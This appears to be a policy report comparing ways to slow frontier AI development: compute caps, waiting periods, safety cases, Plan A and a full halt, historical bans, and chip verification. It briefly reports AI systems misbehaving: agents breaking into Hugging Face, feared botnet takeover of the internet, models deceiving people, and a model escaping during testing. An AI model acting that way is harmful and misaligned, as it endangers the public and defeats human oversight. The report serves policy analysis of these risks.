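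A capability freeze prohibits using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research, whereas under a waiting period the best permitted model keeps improving. Under a freeze, companies could still train better models and run more copies of the permitted ones, but the AIs doing their research would not become more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two of the group's forecasters, consider caps about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a wait or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately, while a wait or freeze does more once AI systems carry out most of the research.

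A government could instead make approval depend on a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the same kind of structured argument inside a central project. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland and colleagues described a version in which independent assessors would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from each company, and the government might require that risk to stay below 1 per cent per month. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

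In principle, this is the best-targeted of the four rules, because a company could go faster by making its systems safer. For example, it might choose an algorithm that needs ten times as much compute but is easier to control. But nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell 1 per cent from 5 per cent, so a careless or politically motivated assessor could approve almost anything. The delay is also unpredictable, since it could last only as long as a company takes to write a convincing safety case, or indefinitely if the company doesn't have one.

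### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first called for pacing in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: since the summer, AI systems had been speeding up AI research considerably, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

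The same essay argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is much more to study. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. His claim depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which also largely determines the best delay in Bostrom's model.

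In the November essay, Amodei nevertheless calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. The point about authoritarian states is a good reason not to pause alone, but it does not count against an agreement that China also kept and that both sides could verify.

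Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

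Anthropic has taken two small steps on its own. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future models. It also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

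### How the model works

The group's AI Futures Model treats AI progress as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better software comes from research, which needs people or AI systems to think of ideas and write code, and compute to run experiments. As models improve, they do more of this work, which speeds up software progress and leads to better models. A compute cap reduces the number of experiments and the amount of AI labour a company can run, while a waiting period makes the AI labour less capable.

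The simulation estimates when AI will reach several milestones. With an Automated Coder, the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

The forecasters extrapolate from current trends to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They first used time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any would. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume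 that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If that amount doubled every six months, an uplift of 2 today would become 3 in six months and 5 in a year.

The delays also depend on what would happen without any new rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They relied heavily on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were between 1.3 and 3 times the past rate.

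### What the simulations found

| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent research compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI research) | About a year |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
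| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Larsen and Dean made the estimate for the cap, which they call rough, and Lifland made the others. A simple calculation gives a similar result for the cap. Cutting the research share from 66 to 15 per cent divides research compute by 4.4. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's race model, the company's research compute would then run about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. A fixed cap sets the company back only once, because its research compute then grows as quickly as before, so a regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening the limit.

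A waiting period has the opposite pattern. It slows progress only a little while people do most of the research, since they can carry on with a slightly older model, but it slows progress more when AI does most of the work and each new model is much better than the last. The delays also accumulate, because weaker AI researchers take longer to produce the next model, which is then held back as well. A 60 to 90 day wait could therefore delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by up to five months.

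The six-week delay hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive because the rest of the company's research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and data, then use the results when training begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The delay can still matter to Anthropic, which might lose customers if a rival released a better model first.

The figures for the waiting periods are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer period also assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might therefore avoid it by making many modest updates. All the estimates assume that companies obey the rules, but a company could violate even a waiting period by running its newest model on chips that nobody audits.

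Other models of research give different estimates of how much caps and waiting periods would slow progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. With only human labour, dividing compute by 4.4 would cut progress to about half its former speed. If AI systems on the same chips did all the work, labour would fall by the same factor, and progress would drop to less than a quarter of its former speed. Tadepalli also argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company had also expanded its research compute. If so, a waiting period would achieve less than the AI Futures Project expects, and a limit on research compute would be more useful.

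*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model with no runaway feedback loop, in which the growth rate of AI time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every eight. In this model, slower data centre construction would keep adding to the delay for as long as it lasted, while a cap on the share of compute used for research would mostly cause a one-time delay.

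The forecasts in the table come from one group's model, and nobody has yet tested them by imposing a strict cap or a long wait. The group's past forecasts have been respectable but not precise. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That shift is longer than any delay in the table, so the table is more useful for comparing rules than for the exact number of weeks.

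Several observations would help test the model. If AI has not taken over most AI research by the end of 2027, its forecast of what happens without a slowdown was probably too fast. Anthropic's 14-day waits allow safety projects, so the company could use them to give its old and new models to different teams doing comparable safety work and measure how much faster the new model makes them. If the difference is small, short waits will have little effect. If companies published the share of their compute that goes to capability research, the figures would show whether those with smaller shares progress more slowly. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 could provide similar evidence if the company released data on its research output.

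### A first attempt to write the rules into law

In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which includes a research compute cap and a waiting period. Both would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the bill might, "quite optimistically", add about a year of delay. They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral, but much of their analysis is critical of the bill.

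The bill does not yet state the size of the cap or the length of the wait, and it exempts models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that limit could already beat the older, larger ones that a wait of several months would allow. If so, a company could obey the wait and lose almost nothing. The cap would start in April 2027, but independent checks of compute shares would not begin until October 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for the first milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is May 2027. If he is right, the rules would be in force for only weeks before then.

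### Plan A and a full halt

The AI Futures Project's main proposal would last much longer than any of these rules. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would take control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

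Companies would keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. These systems would work on alignment in closely guarded data centres, and a moratorium on superintelligence would last until they had made enough progress.

Plan S would instead halt the development of more capable AI from the start, along the lines of MIRI's draft agreement. Alexander's main argument against a very long halt is that the agreement might collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI halt also collapsed, the race would start again, perhaps with little more knowledge of safety than before. Chips and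 algorithms would also have improved, so more countries might be able to join it.

Plan A has a second time limit. The group calculates that if China hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. Alexander concludes that the two countries should achieve what they want from the agreement within a decade or two, while it still holds.

Supporters of a halt can reply that governments could use it to destroy AI chips and close or convert the factories that make them, so a country that left the agreement would need years to rebuild the means to race. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed a milder version that would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. The participant thought this might cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

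Removing chips is a good answer to the fear of an immediate new race, but it would make an agreement harder to reach, because the same chips run services people already use. Plan A, by contrast, would allow enormous growth in computing power and produce very capable systems by the mid-2030s. If the agreement collapsed then, the race would resume from a much more dangerous position than today's, although researchers might also know more about alignment.

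Neither plan is safe from a major discovery in algorithms. Another participant wanted to ban researchers from sharing advances, since a sufficiently efficient method could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. One of the scenario's writers objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Trust was also a problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly. The writers do not reject a full halt, and one said Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

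They also disagreed about what people would do with several extra decades. One participant hoped that enhancing human intelligence would produce people better able to solve alignment. The scenario's writer thought that raising the intelligence of the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years. Someone who shares that doubt and expects AI systems to be useful alignment researchers has a reason to prefer Plan A.

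### Too little delay, or too much?

Some critics consider Amodei's measures far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow down to 85. If six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, the 14-day waits would add at most 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, where research continues with older models, the delay is only about four weeks even for the later milestone.

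Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to do so with an example. If AI had an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead but only 60 per cent with anyone else, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Suppose a pause that every company joined would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Anthropic should then stop for good only if it thought the others were at least 57 per cent likely to follow.

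Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if no one else pauses. If a failed attempt lowered the chance of a good outcome only from 80 to 78 per cent, the pause would be worthwhile if the others were at least about 12 per cent likely to join. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the case against stopping alone is much weaker when the pause is short and reversible.

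Opponents of a domestic slowdown fear it would hand the lead to China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a year's delay could erase it if Chinese companies kept their present pace. Lifland and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This effect would last only while China was behind, and its size would depend on how much China's progress relies on American work.

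In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If both companies would otherwise spend 66 per cent of their compute on research, capping the American company's share at 15 per cent would leave it with about a fifth less research compute than its rival. By Parrack's estimate of how compute affects speed, its research would then be roughly a tenth slower than its rival's, so it would lose a little over a month of its lead in a year under the cap. A cap of about 38 per cent would leave it with twice its rival's research compute, but would delay dangerous systems much less than a 15 per cent cap would.

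The calculation would be too optimistic if China pooled its chips in one project, if export controls failed, or if Chinese companies could copy American advances with fewer resources than they would need to make their own. Parrack accepts that theft could erase the American lead overnight, but sees this as another reason to slow down, because American companies need time to protect their models from a foreign government.

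## What happened when other technologies were banned or restricted

The simulated delays assume that companies obey the rules. Historical records show who obeyed limits on older technologies, who cheated and how long the limits lasted.

### Recombinant DNA: from a ban to graded rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered laboratory bacterium could spread a new disease or cause cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind made bacteria resistant to antibiotics they did not already resist. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria.

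Nobody inspected laboratories, but Berg recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists universally observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. The field was small, and many researchers depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The committee had also proposed an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next. The Statement on Superintelligence has no such fixed point for review.

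In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, they argued for three and a half days before voting to resume most recombinant DNA research with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped launch the moratorium on the research but now wanted to end it without such strict rules.

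The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Laboratory coats and a ban on eating were enough for the lowest level, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For the two higher levels, scientists also had to use bacteria and viruses that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, an early safe-design rule. A few experiments remained forbidden, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. An NIH committee adopted the provisional rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the conference, and restrictions were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978.

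This is the clearest example of a ban turning into a restriction, but it was an easy test of the rules. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, so the episode cannot show whether the rules would have contained a dangerous organism. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the conference by what people learned later, and on the evidence of 1975 a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice.

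The moratorium is also evidence about how much people can learn during a pause. The scientists at Asilomar did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and the forbidden experiments were the most likely way to find out. That supports the objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns just as fast without using a technology. But scientists could answer some of the questions with only more time to think. Fredrickson says that one working group had already considered how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become dangerous. The debate moved too fast for participants to absorb this, and scientists dismissed the danger only after another conference in 1977.

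Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, which involved more money and deeper ethical disagreements. In 1974, the scientists themselves warned of the risks, before there was a biotechnology industry to oppose them. AI researchers have also warned about their own research, but many of them work for companies that depend on it.

### Limits on research funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not limit private or state funding.

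*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much this slowed American research. It counted how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy. The American share could have fallen simply because science was growing abroad, so the study made the same comparison for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered that field at about the same time, and it faced no new limits. The difference between the two fields gives an estimate of the policy's effect.

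American scientists published about 59 per cent fewer stem-cell papers than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent fewer from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Leading universities recovered almost completely, partly because they found private donors. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, for example, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American institutions recovered less. Work with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

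The policy may not have caused the whole decline, which began in 2001. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the new president's plans may have discouraged researchers. The method also misses new lines of research that did not build on the 16 papers. Still, the pattern suggests that limiting one source of money in one country delays research by a few years, until researchers find other money or partners abroad. A similar limit would slow frontier AI even less, because private companies pay for most of it. A cap on research compute would be harder to avoid at home because it would bind the companies themselves, but work could still move abroad.

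The US government tried a stricter limit in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza in its own laboratories. It paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind while officials wrote a new policy. Twenty-one projects are too few for a comparison like the one for stem cells, but these events show that a restriction can turn back into a ban when a government loses confidence in it.

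### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon decided to give up biological weapons, a step that Bill Joy later took as a model. The Biological Weapons Convention followed, which states signed in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The convention forbids developing or producing biological weapons but has no inspectors.

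The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly kept developing biological weapons. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, its leaders began a new phase of the programme in about 1972, using genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or hardier than natural ones. Part of the motive came from scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and some biologists pointed to the military uses of modern genetics to get their government to invest in it. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* reports that estimates of the programme's staff at its height generally range from 25,000 to 60,000.

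In 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Jamestown Foundation reports that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused it. Western governments had suspected this, but they learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected in October 1989. In 1992, Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention and ordered it to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to denying the violation, and the biological weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas believes that parts of the programme continue.

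Soviet scientists also attended Asilomar, where one of them said that politics could not divide the scientific community. By then, their government had decided to use the new genetics for weapons. Berg's claim that everyone observed the moratorium can only apply to the laboratories that other scientists knew about.

The convention may still have done some good. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but warned that it still has no way to verify compliance. However, many governments had other reasons to avoid biological weapons, which are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own population. Governments would be more tempted to build a powerful AI system because it could also run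 factories and design medicines. The Soviet case is therefore a strong reason not to rely on an AI treaty without inspections, but weaker evidence against one with them.

### Nuclear weapons: inspections and unequal access

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing moved underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. A rule that limited only the largest AI training runs could similarly lead companies to shift to work that is harder for inspectors to detect.

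The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for them. It has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country to test a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. This suggests that a ban can influence behaviour before it becomes law, especially when cheating is easy to detect. But the older nuclear powers had already carried out hundreds of tests and could replace many of them with computer simulations, so they gave up relatively little by stopping.

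The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bans nuclear weapons for most of its members but lets five states keep theirs. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the IAEA check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers the treaty one of the strongest precedents for AI because it combines binding commitments with technical inspections.

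In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one cause of this restraint, since the superpowers also protected their allies and pressed them not to build bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006. International inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons has been valuable even with four additional nuclear states. But Bostrom warned that one violation of a ban on self-replicating machines could be too many, and the same could be true of superintelligence.

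The treaty's unequal rules also matter for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they see restraint as a shared benefit. On this view, China is unlikely to accept a ban that exempts an American project, while a ban with no exemptions, such as the one in MIRI's drafts, would at least not write an American lead into law.

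### Human cloning and gene editing

After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human beings. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. About 70 countries also prohibit starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because the changes could pass to later generations.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but the penalties were unclear. A court later sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and found that his team had forged ethics documents. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. The authorities discovered the births only because He wanted recognition for them, so a scientist who kept quiet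 might not have been caught.

These bans apply mainly to pregnancies, and many countries still allow some research on embryos. *Trust in Science* explains that research is harder to separate from use with recombinant DNA because microbes can escape the laboratory and multiply. Frontier AI is more like the microbes than the embryos in this respect, because a model could escape during testing.

Demand for cloned or edited children has also been low. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead, and no army or large industry expects to gain much from cloning people.

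### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of many of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them without convincing evidence of safety, and asked funders not to support the work.

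The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so it is too early to call this a success. But the timing helps, because no company or government would have to give up an existing product. Chemists can also keep making individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine, without building a whole organism. Drawing such a line before superintelligence is harder, because each step towards it can also be a profitable product.

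### Autonomous weapons: 13 years of talks

Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control. At a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed to develop rules within two years. The conference chair said the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The states have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

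Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. Activists say armed drones that strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, ABC News reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The delay has therefore given armies time to adopt the weapons and develop an interest in keeping them.

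After years of unsuccessful talks, three governments completed the 1963 nuclear test ban in less than two weeks. This supports MIRI's plan to begin with the United States and China. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, a consensus among 128 states would probably come too late.

### Where frontier AI fits

The table roughly rates how easily outsiders can see each activity, how many actors can do it and how much they could gain.

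| Technology | Visibility | Capable actors | Commercial value | Military value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low, but scientists knew each other | A small field | High, but still in the future | Possibly high | Short moratorium, then restrictions |
| Biological weapons | Low | Many states | Almost none | Uncertain | Large secret violation |
| Nuclear weapons | High for tests, lower for hidden plants | Few at first, later dozens | High for reactors, none for bombs | Very high | Nine nuclear states |
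| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Low | Many laboratories | Low | Almost none | One known violation, in gene editing |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | None yet | Low | Uncertain | Too early to judge |
| Autonomous weapons | Low, because software can make a weapon autonomous | Many states | Moderate | High | No binding rules |
| Frontier AI | High for large data centres, low for algorithms | A few companies | Very high | Very high | Undecided |

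Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its military value and its dependence on large facilities and a few suppliers. This dependence makes inspections more promising than they were for biological weapons. But inspectors can't detect chips by their radiation, as they can nuclear material, and a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied and spread. Hatz also notes that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

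None of these cases is a lasting ban on a technology with both great commercial and great military value. The nearest in commercial value is recombinant DNA, where scientists replaced a narrow ban with restrictions before the industry grew. The lack of such a ban is a reason to expect strong resistance to a ban on frontier AI, and to prefer limits that leave most profitable uses legal. It does not prove that a ban would fail, since governments have rarely tried to ban such a technology.

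### The limits of historical comparison

A ban can look successful when nobody seriously wanted the technology. Suppose governments banned 50 technologies, only ten of which people seriously wanted. If the other 40 went unused, along with three of the ten, the bans would seem to have worked in 43 of 50 cases, or 86 per cent. Among the technologies people wanted, the figure would be only 30 per cent. Superintelligence certainly belongs among the wanted technologies, while human cloning probably does not.

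Secrecy also makes bans look better than they are. Someone who counted successful treaties in 1978 might have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because evidence of Soviet violations from the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the main defections came later. Other errors make bans look worse than they are. If a ban delays a technology by 20 years and then collapses, people may remember only the collapse, even though the delay could have been very valuable. Lists of successful restraint may also omit technologies that scientists quietly abandoned early.

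Researchers could reduce these errors by choosing cases based on how much governments and companies wanted the technology before anyone restricted it, and looking at the outcomes only afterward. They would still have few cases and couldn't observe what would have happened without the ban. Hatz reports similar doubts among the scholars in the review, but argues that comparisons are useful even when technologies differ. They can help policymakers avoid particular mistakes, such as proposing an agreement that one side sees as a permanent disadvantage. They can also show that governments have seriously considered proposals that now seem extreme, such as international control of atomic energy in 1946.

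## Whether compliance could be checked

The Soviet Union could hide a large biological weapons programme partly because the treaty gave nobody the right to look for it. An AI agreement could provide for inspectors, but how much they could discover would depend on what the agreement prohibits. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so a large run is hard to hide. Restrictions on algorithm research would be harder to check, because an idea for a better algorithm may exist only in one person's notes. Inspectors could not check a safe-design rule by monitoring hardware and power alone, because a permitted model and a prohibited one can use the same chips and electricity.

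| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No training run exceeds the limit | Chips, electricity, records of computing jobs |
| Research ban | Nobody is developing forbidden methods | People, code, small experiments |
| Research compute cap | The company's research share stays below the limit | Records for all the company's chips |
| Waiting period | Nobody uses the new model for AI research | The same records, including which model each job runs |
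| Safe-design rule | The system has a permitted design | Training code, data and tests of the model |
| Limit on release | Only approved users have access | Customer records and security checks |

Compliance with a ban on systems with certain abilities is hard to check in advance, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Inspectors could test the finished model, but by then the developer would already have it.

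To check compliance with a safe-design rule, outsiders would have to see code and data that companies keep secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits with this access, which would also cover systems that a company uses only internally. They describe four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. Auditors could confirm that a company followed an approved design, but not that the design was safe.

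### Following the chips

Compute is easier to check than ideas because inspectors can measure it and few companies have much of it, as the United Nations (2025) noted in a brief on verification. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have inspectors track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

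Governments would then register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and record the location, type and serial numbers of its chips. They would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days in advance. Even a broken chip would count until officials certified its destruction. The drafters hope to have clusters above 10,000 H100s monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the rest.

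Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to register. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. With more work, they could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below 10,000 chips.

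How much this matters depends on the compute threshold. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits in four proposals, assuming, as MIRI does, that chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| Cluster | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI's agreement) | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) |
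|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks, but it would be far too slow to break a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, though it also permits much more capable models.

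Once a site is on the register, inspectors can compare a random sample of its chips with the records. If 5 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate such visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. They advise inspectors to make sure the machines work, because prosecutors in a 2026 smuggling case alleged that the defendants had used replicas.

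A cheaper method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce this check within about a year. It reveals nothing about the owner's work, but it is little help while chips are in transit or storage.

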